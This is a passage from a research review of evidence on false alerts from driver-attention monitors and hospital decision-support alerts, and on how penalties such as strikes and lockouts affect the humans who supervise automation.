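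Each group had only eight students, and the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses is not universal. An earlier drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens, *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, found more separate effects, with false alarms hurting performance on the task the alarm was for and misses hurting performance on the other task. Vasquez cites two other simulator studies in which participants trusted an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. The results may differ because the consequences of each error depend on the task, as with fire alarms, where most people would mind a false alarm less than a missed fire.

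A more basic difference is that these voice alarms were about a gauge, which students could check, while a driver monitor's reminders are about the driver's own attention. A driver who is looking at the road already knows the reminder is wrong, so double-checking can't explain a slow response to it, although habit and irritation might.

A slow response to an alert matters much more when it can lead to a strike. Suppose a driver has learned that the first reminder is usually mistaken and waits for the second or third before responding. One day the driver really is looking at a phone, waits as usual and gets a strike. The strike is correct under the rule, since the driver was inattentive and ignored several warnings, but earlier false alerts helped cause it. An audit that checked only whether each strike was deserved would miss this effect.

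### Staying within the monitor's limits

A newer experiment, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), tested a gaze monitor with up-to-date thresholds. In it, 45 people took a simulated city commute five times in a car that drove itself, with a break of a day or two between drives. The monitor warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. If a driver kept looking away, the warnings escalated until the system shut itself off. Drivers had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach.

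For 22 of the drivers, the car handled every situation correctly until the last drive. For the other 23, the car announced five times per drive that it could not continue and gave them four seconds to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without warning for both groups. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.8 seconds before hitting the barrier.

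Of the 22 drivers used to a flawless car, 19 stepped in only after passing the sign. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who hit the barrier. Of the 23 drivers used to takeovers, 15 stepped in after the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision and one crashed. This group also reacted significantly faster.

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experience of the car's limits keeps trust realistic and drivers alert. This is plausible, but the groups took part at different times of year, and drivers were not assigned to them at random. The drivers in the takeover group already reported lower trust before their first drive, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed from the start.

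Drivers in both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, in both the first drive and the last. They could do this without getting a warning, because the monitor's thresholds allow short glances away for nearly a third of the time. The length of individual glances did seem to change with practice, although the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The crashes show that some drivers react dangerously late even with a monitor of this kind, but they don't show that the monitor was useless, because the study had no group without one.

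This is a problem for penalties based on gaze. A driver can stay within the limits and still fail to notice a barrier, while another gets a warning for looking aside for six seconds on an empty road. Tighter limits would catch more risky glances, but they would also bring back the frequent reminders that annoyed the two-second group on the test track. Nkusi and colleagues suggest instead that monitors should adapt to each driver's gaze history, for example by tracking how many glances exceed about one second. This might catch a gradual decline in a driver's monitoring without bothering other drivers. But if the camera regularly misread a driver's eyes, those errors would make that driver's limits stricter and stricter.

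### Taking the automation away

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) came closer to testing a lockout. Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times per drive, which forced them to look away. Each person drove under three arrangements:

- In one drive, they steered the whole time.
- In another, they steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over the steering as a backup.
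- In the third, the car steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then it handed the steering back to them. They had to look at the screen for about 4.5 seconds to get the automation back.

The third arrangement is a very short lockout, and Cabrall and colleagues describe handing back control as a way existing systems penalize an inattentive supervisor. This arrangement produced larger maximum steering errors than the backup arrangement, and drivers liked it less. This is unsurprising because drivers got the steering back when they were least able to use it. The simulated steering could also jump at that moment, because the physical wheel had not been turning with the car.

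This is a strong argument against starting a lockout in the middle of a lapse, a problem that a suspension beginning after the car has stopped would not have. It is not evidence about penalties in general, because the experimenters had told people to look away, so nobody could avoid the lockout by behaving better.

The study may also have mismeasured where drivers were looking, because the software counted a driver as looking away whenever the eye tracker could not detect their eyes. This was often correct, since drivers turned their heads towards the CD player. But if the tracker failed to detect the eyes of a driver who was watching the road, the system would have taken the automation away by mistake. Cabrall and colleagues recommended a better eye tracker for future work.

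### Making supervisors answer for their work

The best experimental case for holding supervisors responsible comes from research on *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. This research began in the 1990s in simulated cockpits, with aids far simpler than current AI.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong instructions for six other events. The students using it knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, but on average they followed it in 3.92 of the six cases.

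The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. It weakened *vigilance*, the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long watch, but its help with the 88 events it handled correctly outweighed that loss. Similarly, the supervisor of a mostly reliable system is there to catch rare failures, which are also the events the supervisor is most likely to miss.

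Making people accountable seems to reduce automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less of the bias. A follow-up, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), found that students who were made accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less prone to it than other students.

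A later experiment supports this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. So accountability may be most useful when the machine is least reliable, presumably because people then stop following it blindly.

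Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and make fewer mistakes, without one causing the other. An experimenter's instruction may also add little to the responsibility professionals already feel. Paid content moderators and hospital doctors are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

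Accountability in these studies also differs from a strike, because it means expecting to explain a decision to another person who can examine it and listen. A penalty triggered by a camera requires no explanation. If people check more carefully because they expect to explain themselves, the experiments support having a colleague ask the supervisor about a decision, and offer much less support for an automatic penalty. No participant was blamed for something they had not done, so the experiments can't show how quickly the benefit would vanish if supervisors found the blame arbitrary.

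### Punishing innocent players

The economists Rizzolli and Stanca tested their prediction about risk aversion in two experiments in which people could steal money from other participants. The experimenters varied the probabilities that a thief would escape punishment and that an honest person would be punished.

Both errors increased stealing, and wrongful punishment increased it more. A small calculation shows why risk aversion could produce this. Suppose a player has €10, can steal €6 and faces a fine of €9, and that satisfaction grows with the square root of money. A fine takes an honest player from €10 to €1, a loss of 2.16 units of satisfaction. The same fine takes a thief from €16 to €7, a loss of only 1.35 units. One percentage point of wrongful punishment therefore weakens deterrence about 1.6 times as much as one percentage point of missed thefts. (The amounts are invented.)

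Rizzolli and Stanca then compared treatments in which stealing offered the same expected gain in satisfaction, and found that the two errors had the same effect. Neither loss aversion, which in theory could have made wrongful punishment worse still, nor a special dislike of unjust punishment played a significant role. People seemed to respond to the risk of a mistaken fine as they would to any other possible loss.

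This suggests that the two errors may be closer to equal for supervisors than they were in the theft game. An inattentive driver gains no money to offset a later lockout, so the penalty hurts careless and careful drivers about equally. However, a one-off game between strangers is a poor test of resentment. A driver who pays monthly for a feature, or a moderator whose job depends on a score, has much more reason to resent a mistake and more time to act on it.

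In a game reported in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), one person could take money from another, and a third person decided on uncertain evidence whether to punish. The expected probability of punishment strongly influenced whether people took the money, but the size of the punishment did not. This conflicts with the deterrence formula, in which a company can make up for errors with bigger penalties. If this result carries over to supervisors, lengthening a suspension from one week to two would mainly add to the harm done by false strikes. The result would also be a reason to avoid rare checks with severe penalties, which theory treats as equivalent to frequent checks with mild ones.

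Severity had a more complicated effect in a theft game by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair, cited by Rizzolli and Stanca. The threat of punishment could crowd out honest behaviour, although a severe enough penalty did deter theft. A driver who watches the road out of a sense of duty might similarly begin to treat attention as a requirement and do only the minimum to avoid a penalty. This is a guess, since nobody has run this experiment with supervisors.

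Punishment based on poor information can also leave everyone worse off. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) tested this with a *public goods game*, in which group members choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared fund that benefits them all. Members can then pay to punish others. Punishment usually raises contributions when players can see what everyone gave. In this experiment, players saw only an unreliable signal of each other's contributions, but they still punished. When the signal was noisy enough, punishment no longer kept contributions high, and groups ended up with less than they would have had without it.

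Unlike in a car or a workplace, the players punished one another, and no company decided when the evidence was good enough. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people will hold back when their evidence is weak. An employer who sees someone's name in a log entry may well act on it, even knowing that the software is sometimes wrong.

Baumann and Friehe's third-party punishers were similarly rigid. Better evidence made them more likely to punish, as it should, but they did not require stronger proof for harsher punishments. A sensible system of warnings, lockouts and suspensions would. In a more recent experiment, *Miscarriage of justice in judges' mind*, Ottone and Ponzano (2025) had participants act as judges and decide not only whether to convict but also how severely to punish, knowing that they could convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Participants used the two decisions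 together to balance these errors, a behavior Ottone and Ponzano call "compensatory leniency".

Strike systems usually lack this second choice, since every strike counts the same however strong the evidence. A company could copy the judges by recording half a strike when the evidence is weak, or by treating the first uncertain strike as a warning. This would do little for a driver whom the camera misreads every day, but it would reduce the harm from an occasional misreading.

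### What a direct test would need

An experiment on the effects of false strikes would have to separate three things that existing studies combine: how many alerts people get, how many of those are false, and whether a penalty follows. It could give every supervisor the same number of reminders and vary the share that were false. Half of the people in each condition would also collect strikes and, after the last one, lose access to the automation or some of their pay. Experimenters would have to script the false reminders while watching the person's gaze, because a real monitor would give different people different numbers of them.

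The most important outcome is whether the supervisor catches an unannounced failure. Participants can be properly surprised only once, so each provides a single yes-or-no result. Each of the four groups would need about 80 people, or 320 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of supervisors who react from 80% to 60%. That is nearly six times as many people as took part on the test track.

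## Recordings and road tests of driver monitoring

Participants in the experiments faced no lasting penalty for ignoring an alert, but drivers on public roads can lose the automation for the rest of a trip. Video from inside their cars can show what they were doing beforehand. The most detailed recordings come from *Finding windows of opportunity*, the month-long study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot.

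Cameras filmed each driver's face and hands, the centre screen and the road ahead. Annotators recorded, frame by frame, where the driver looked, how many hands touched the wheel and what else the driver was doing during every attention reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. All but 72 stopped at the first stage, a silent icon on the centre screen with a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded tones. Sixteen of the 72 escalations ended in a lockout, in which a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed and Autosteer stayed off for the rest of the trip.

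These lockouts seem to be the closest thing to strikes in any published recording, because Tesla now puts the same event on the car's record, but in the study the consequences ended with the trip.

### Alerts to people holding the wheel

Tesla required Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel. Many alerts went to people who were doing so:

| Stage reached | Events | Hands visible on video | Of these, at least one hand on the wheel beforehand | Eyes visible on video |
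|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert only | 3,786 | 3,082 | 1,600 (52%) | 2,557 |
| Escalated | 72 | 46 | 31 (67%) | 30 |
| Escalated to lockout | 16 | 9 | 8 (89%) | 5 |

The 16 lockouts also count among the 72 escalations.

This happened because the cars measured only steering force. While Autopilot steers, a hand that rests on the rim and moves with it adds almost no force, and on a straight motorway the wheel barely moves. So the more smoothly a driver's hands follow the wheel, the more likely an alert becomes. Drivers can also easily satisfy the sensor without paying attention. They cleared 14% of the alerts by rolling a thumb wheel that also sets the car's speed, and 3% by nudging the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

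By the letter of Tesla's rule, then, about half of the first alerts were mistaken. But holding the wheel is weak evidence of watching the road. Some non-driving activity, from using a phone to chatting with a passenger, took place around 55% of the alerts that annotators could code. How many alerts went to drivers who held the wheel and did nothing else? The study reports the two shares but not their overlap, and on their own they allow any answer from none to 45%. Even that range depends on the definition, since a driver who is chatting may be attentive and one who is staring out of the side window may not be. (The 44% false-reminder rate from the test track rests on a different standard, reviewers' judgement of whether the driver was attentive.)

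A false alert also makes a driver who was watching the road look away to read it, even if they clear it at once. Drivers spent an estimated 77% of the ten seconds before a first alert looking at the road, windows or mirrors. During the alert this fell to 56%, while the share spent looking at the centre screen rose from 12% to 32%.

The cars in the study had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor drivers. The figures therefore apply to steering sensors and are weak evidence about newer Teslas that rely mainly on the camera.

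### Whether the lockouts were deserved

In the table, the share of drivers holding the wheel rises with severity mainly because of timing, so the rise is weak evidence that mistaken alerts were more likely to escalate. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week but only 43% in the fourth, and 38 of the 72 escalations came in the first week. If holding the wheel had no effect on escalation, timing alone would put a hand on the wheel before about 63% to 75% of escalations, depending on how quickly the share fell between those weeks. The actual figure was 67%. Drivers were holding the wheel before eight of the nine lockouts, which is more than timing would suggest, but chance could easily produce such a gap in nine events. After accounting for the week and the driver, the study's own regression found the opposite pattern, with 15% lower odds of escalation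 for every additional ten percentage points of time with two hands on the wheel.

Some lockouts may still have been undeserved, because three escalations went straight from the silent first stage to the lockout. A driver who was watching the road and missed the icon would have heard nothing until the car had withdrawn Autosteer.

The video does not show whether this happened, because darkness and dark sunglasses often hid the driver's eyes. Annotators could see where the driver was looking in 68% of first-stage alerts, but in only 42% of escalations and five of the 16 lockouts.

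*Finding windows of opportunity* nevertheless concludes that "drivers who use the technology appropriately will be unaffected" by lockouts, while other drivers, possibly high-risk ones, may need them. The distribution of lockouts partly supports this. Ten of the 14 drivers had none, three had four between them, and one had 12. A sensor that misread everyone equally would not produce this pattern, but one that misread a particular driver's grip could. Testing the claim would require identifying appropriate users from video of whole trips and then counting their lockouts. The study coded only the time around alerts, so it cannot independently establish who was using the system appropriately.

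If all four lockouts of the three less affected drivers were false, everyone except the driver with 12 lockouts would average one false strike each about every 91 days. If a suspension takes five strikes within 3.5 days, random strikes at that rate would practically never cause one.

The driver with 12 lockouts had at least five of them in the first week, since the group had nine that week and everyone else had only four in the whole month. Five would have been enough for a suspension under the three-strike limit that Tesla now applies to cars without a cabin camera. The researchers attribute the 12 lockouts to a persistent tendency to disengage from driving. They may well be right, but the published figures do not rule out a sensor that repeatedly failed to detect this driver's hands, and this one person accounts for most of the evidence on serious penalties.

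Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within minutes, two of them after two seconds. The researchers suspect that the lockout message was easy to miss or hard to understand. If so, these drivers may not have learned much even from a deserved lockout.

### Learning to nudge

The drivers' behaviour changed considerably over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
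| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalations per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Hand on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

First alerts became 26% more frequent, and escalations became 64% less frequent. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

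Multiplying the alert rate by the share of drivers holding the wheel shows a sharper change. Alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell by about a third, from roughly 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. The monitor's apparent accuracy improved greatly, but only because drivers followed the rule less, which is an example of the base-rate effect in real driving.

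The fall in escalations could mean that these drivers learned to pay attention, or that they learned only to do what the monitor required. But around first-stage alerts, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and doing other things, which fits only the second explanation. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

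Mistaken alerts may have helped drivers learn this lesson. In the first week, most alerts went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, as instructed. Holding the wheel did not prevent alerts, but nudging it cleared them, so a driver could reasonably have concluded that there was little point in holding on. This is a guess, since the study did not report drivers' reasons.

The figures may also exaggerate the decline in attention, because they cover only the time around alerts. If attentive drivers learned to nudge the wheel before an alert appeared, their attentive moments would drop out of the sample, and measured attention would fall even if nobody had become more careless.

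A companion study of 29 Volvo drivers, which IIHS summarizes, gives little reason to think that better reminders alone solve the problem. Drivers whose cars had updated reminders were still busy with something else for more than 30% of the time they used the automation. The researchers could not say whether the update had any effect, because they had recruited this group differently.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, found a similar rise in warnings over a longer period. They filmed 30 Utah commuters for six to eight weeks in cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac. Among drivers who received any warnings, the rate ranged from about one every half hour (0.03 a minute) to one every 31 seconds (1.93 a minute). Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance they could quiet with gentle pressure on the wheel or a glance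 at the road.

The researchers suspect that drivers monitored less as they grew comfortable, but say the cause is unclear. They did not code whether each warning was justified. All but one of the participants drove a car that measured steering force, so the increase in warnings could just as easily have come from a looser grip as from less attention to the road.

This study has a comparison that the Tesla study lacks, because on one randomly chosen day each week the researchers told participants not to use the automation. Smartphone use rose over the weeks, and the trend did not differ significantly between driving with and without automation. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because people were still conscious of the camera. So some of the apparent adaptation to a monitor may be people getting used to an unfamiliar car, or forgetting that researchers are filming them.

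### Testers who look away on purpose

Reviewers of recordings of ordinary drivers have to work out who was paying attention, but in a road test the tester already knows. For *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), researchers from AAA, the American motoring organization, took their hands off the wheel and looked down while driving four cars on a Californian toll road. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic.

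The two cars with monitoring cameras, a Cadillac and a Subaru, alerted the testers after five to eight seconds on average. That was about 50 seconds sooner than the Tesla and the Hyundai, which relied on the steering wheel. The Tesla consistently alerted them after 37 to 39 seconds, but the Hyundai took between less than 20 seconds and about two minutes to react to the same behaviour. If a penalty depended on a monitor like the Hyundai's, two equally inattentive drivers could be treated very differently, and neither could learn where the limit was.

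The Cadillac and Subaru use infrared cameras, which worked as well at night as by day. Low sun on the tester's face modestly delayed both cars' alerts when the tester looked down without turning their head. Such a delay is a miss rather than a false alert, but it shows that light can affect how a production camera reads a driver's eyes.

AAA also asked its testers to avoid alerts by moving their hands, heads and eyes, without using gadgets. On average, they were inattentive for more than two minutes between alerts in the cars with cameras, and more than five minutes in the others. A driver who tries to fool the monitor may therefore get fewer strikes than one who is careless.

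Even cars of the same model can differ. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested three 2018 cars on a motorway for *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, a study funded by the US transport department. The driver kept his hands off the wheel and answered each alert immediately. At 70 mph, Tesla's specification implied an alert about every 25 seconds, but the typical interval was 32 seconds, and one alert came after only 11. In five of 149 cycles, Autopilot handed control back to the driver after he had answered the alert, when it should have resumed steering. These events were not lockouts, and the car may have treated a firm nudge of the wheel as a takeover.

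The three cars ran different software versions on the motorway, and one had different hardware, so the study cannot show how much two identical cars would vary. Software differences are also a problem for someone who supervises the same car every day, because an overnight update could change when alerts appear.

### Cameras that misread attentive drivers

*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), a test by the British car magazine What Car?, checked for false alerts. A tester drove each of six new cars around a ten-mile loop that mimicked rural roads, keeping their eyes on the road as much as possible. The cameras in the Mazda, Lexus, Kia and Volvo raised no false distraction alerts on this lap, while the MG's raised two and the Leapmotor's three.

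Four of these five alerts came when the driver looked away for a good reason. One followed a glance out of the side window before a manoeuvre, and another followed a glance to the side near a junction. The other two, one in each car, came while the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel. The camera correctly detected that the driver was looking elsewhere, so better eye tracking would not prevent such errors. The monitor would also need data on what was happening on the road and on the car's displays.

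Ten miles without a false alert doesn't prove that a car is free of them, because a monitor that raises one every five miles on average would still raise none in ten miles about 14% of the time. The test also covered warnings in ordinary driving, not escalations or lockouts.

For penalties, a monitor's response when the camera can't see the driver's eyes matters even more. The Lexus repeatedly warned the tester until they raised the seat enough for the camera to see their eyes. It also gave an inattention warning when an arm was in front of the camera. The Kia and the Volvo instead told the driver that the camera was blocked. An error caused by the driver's height, like the one in the Lexus, could recur at every stage of an escalating sequence. A monitor that distinguishes "no view" from "not looking" can switch to another sensor or withhold a strike.

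In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), suppliers and fleet operators reported that cameras had improved greatly in two to three years, including with sunglasses, facial hair, masks and difficult light. They also said it was still hard to make the systems work for all drivers. Since suppliers have an interest in reporting progress, this admission is more informative than their claims of improvement. The review, written for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, also found no agreed way to test the systems that companies add to lorries and other fleet vehicles after purchase. Some of these systems send alerts to managers as well as drivers, so a false alert can reach an employer. Some suppliers have the data reviewed first to confirm the alert, which may catch errors.

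Exact error rates are easier to find for prototypes, but they are a poor guide to cars on the road. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports false alarms in 6% of instances under good light and misses in about 3%. The test involved ten users and an ordinary webcam, and most of the false alarms came when users looked down or covered part of their face with a hand. According to Celona (2026), models trained in laboratories or with a fixed camera position often fail in vehicles with a different interior, driver posture or camera angle. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) notes that harmless actions can also look like distracting ones. For instance, a system might mistake scratching an ear for making a phone call.

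None of these sources gives separate false-alert rates for drivers with sunglasses, beards or masks. An average rate would hide a problem limited to these drivers, since a camera that always misreads one driver in 50 can still have a low overall error rate.

### Failures that the car does not announce

Attribution errors can arise because automation often stops working for reasons that have nothing to do with the driver. Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system, turned on, 14 drivers experienced 265 car-initiated disengagements, or about one every 21 miles. Three quarters happened in daylight and about nine in ten on dry roads. Some followed something the driver did, such as accelerating too hard, but others followed a construction zone or a system fault. A log that recorded only that the automation had ended would not distinguish these from lapses of attention.

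Drivers also risk being penalized by a gaze monitor in the seconds after a disengagement. About 6% of the Cadillac drivers' glances went to the instrument cluster in the ten seconds before a disengagement, compared with 24% in the ten seconds after it. Their attention to the road began to recover only after about six seconds. The drivers were probably trying to find out what had happened, but a monitor that only adds up time with eyes off the road would count these glances against them.

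Some failures trigger no warning. On a closed track, Bauchwitz and Cummings let their three Teslas drift out of the lane with emergency lane assistance switched on. In half of the trials, the car neither sounded an alarm nor steered back. In another test, one of the cars headed for a row of traffic cones on all ten runs and alerted the driver on only three. The same car behaved so erratically on the motorway that the driver had to take over in seven of 23 alert cycles. An employer's tracking software could easily have logged those interventions as sudden manoeuvres by the driver.

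Yang, Ding and colleagues (*Silence Is Not Assurance*, 2026) measured silent failures in 13 production car models with lane keeping assistance. They compared the lane status on each car's display with the confidence of an independent vision system viewing the same road. They then combined both with the driver's steering in a statistical model and estimated that the displays indicated a problem in only 47% of the seconds when lane markings had become hard to perceive (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%).

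In half of the episodes in which the independent system had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never showed a problem. The share was 10% for Honda, 50% for Toyota and Lexus, and 54% for Hyundai. When the display showed no problem and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane.

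These rates come from a collection of difficult driving, and routine driving would contain fewer such episodes. The Honda figure comes from a single model. The estimates also depend heavily on the independent vision system, which can be wrong.

The car's own lane status is an unreliable basis for deciding whether the driver or the automation was at fault. Suppose a company car wanders out of its lane and the log shows the lane status as "detected". An investigator may conclude that the automation was working and the driver was at fault, but the display often reads "detected" when perception has degraded. The opposite error is common too. Only 30% of the "not detected" reports that Yang and colleagues examined fell in seconds when perception had degraded, so the same log would sometimes excuse a driver who was to blame.

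## Hospital trials and records on alerts, overrides and discipline

Hospital software logs how people respond to alerts, and researchers have checked those logs against patients' records far more often than anyone has done the equivalent for cars. The comparison with driving is limited because a driver monitor's reminder is about the driver, while most hospital alerts are about a patient or a prescription. A doctor who orders penicillin for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy sees a warning and can usually *override* it (go ahead anyway) by picking a reason from a list, with no consequences for the doctor.

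Studies of most hospital alerts can therefore show how people respond to frequent needless warnings, but not what a penalty adds. There is much less evidence on discipline. It comes from barcode scanning, software that looks for staff who steal drugs, and AI alerts that nurses feel unable to refuse.

### What an override rate measures

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The range has hardly moved since 2006, when a review by van der Sijs and colleagues put it at 49% to 96%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* still gives those 2006 figures for drug-interaction alerts.

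It is tempting to read a 90% override rate as a 90% false-positive rate, but people also override alerts that are right. To find out how often, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to go through a sample of overrides and judge whether each was appropriate. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough split of all the alerts. These examples use figures from Poly and colleagues' tables:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers approved | Share of all alerts overridden with good reason | Share of all alerts overridden without good reason |
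|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, teaching hospital | 81.9% | 96.5% | 79% | 3% |
| Drug interaction, same study | 68.2% | 62.0% | 42% | 26% |
| Dose, intensive care | 96.8% | 43.9% | 42% | 54% |
| Kidney-related dose, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 23% | 55% |

Doctors overrode the allergy alerts and the kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts.

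*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among prescribers who triggered fewer. This looks like alert fatigue, but these prescribers may also treat more patients with failing kidneys and know when an exception is safe. However, frequent overriders did slightly worse than the rest when reviewers checked their decisions.

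*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked only at the 62 primary-care providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Reviewers approved 338 of their 496 sampled overrides, or 68%. A clinic that disciplined providers for high override rates would therefore punish people whose overrides were mostly right. Some of the overrides that reviewers did not approve involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

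Accepting an alert is no better as evidence that the alert was right. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications and found only 28 that were clinically relevant. Physicians had not overridden 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of those (85%) must have been irrelevant too. (The researchers deliberately chose medications with many overrides, so the share of relevant alerts is probably lower than usual.)

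Sometimes both the alert and the override are reasonable. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* states that an override is "not a direct synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care".

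Prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). They overrode 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and choose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default. Overrides this common reveal almost nothing about a doctor's care, so by Holmstrom's informativeness principle, a hospital should give them almost no weight in judging it.

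Masud and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate another way, by checking whether the patient had received the same drug before. The patient had in 70% of alerts, and in 52% had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure seems more defensible, because the upper one includes the 18% of alerts where the patient had taken the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have revealed the allergy. Even the upper figure is 29 percentage points below the override rate.

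These estimates also depend on the criteria reviewers use to judge overrides. Poly and colleagues list two intensive-care studies by Wong and colleagues that covered overlapping months of 2016 and 2017. Reviewers approved 88.8% of the overridden dose alerts in one and 43.9% in the other. Some of this gap may reflect different alerts, but if a hospital punished every override that its reviewers rejected, the share of overrides punished would be five times as high under the second standard as under the first. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. An error in the criteria would affect all their judgments.

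Some alerts also fire because of what a colleague has or hasn't done. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, which fires if they open the list before the pharmacists have finished their part. Counting an override of that alert against the physician would blame them for the pharmacists' unfinished work.

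Still, all five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want fewer such overrides, just as carmakers have good reason to want drivers to watch the road.

### Slower answers at the bedside

Answering a bedside alarm may mean leaving another patient, whereas overriding an alert takes a click. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each patient's room. They classified alarms by two separate criteria and avoided the term "false alarm". An alarm was *valid* if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and *actionable* if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have.

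Researchers timed how long nurses took to answer potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. They compared each response time with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical alarms reviewed | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Valid | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |
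| Modelled response time after 0–29 needless alarms | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| After 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| After 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, 63% of alarms were accurate but required no action from the nurse, so better sensors would not remove them. The car monitors that warned drivers for glancing sideways at a junction had the same problem.

Modelled response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward, but in the raw ward figures only the slowest responses took longer. Nurses answered half of the alarms within 9.8 minutes after few needless alarms and within 8.3 minutes after 80 or more. The time by which they had answered three quarters of the alarms rose from about 18 minutes to 58.

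It's unclear whether this is fatigue, because the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and a child who sets off 80 alarms may differ from other children in both respects. A nurse may also have learned that a particular child keeps wriggling out of a sensor. Waiting is then reasonable, but dangerous on the rare occasion when the alarm is real. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

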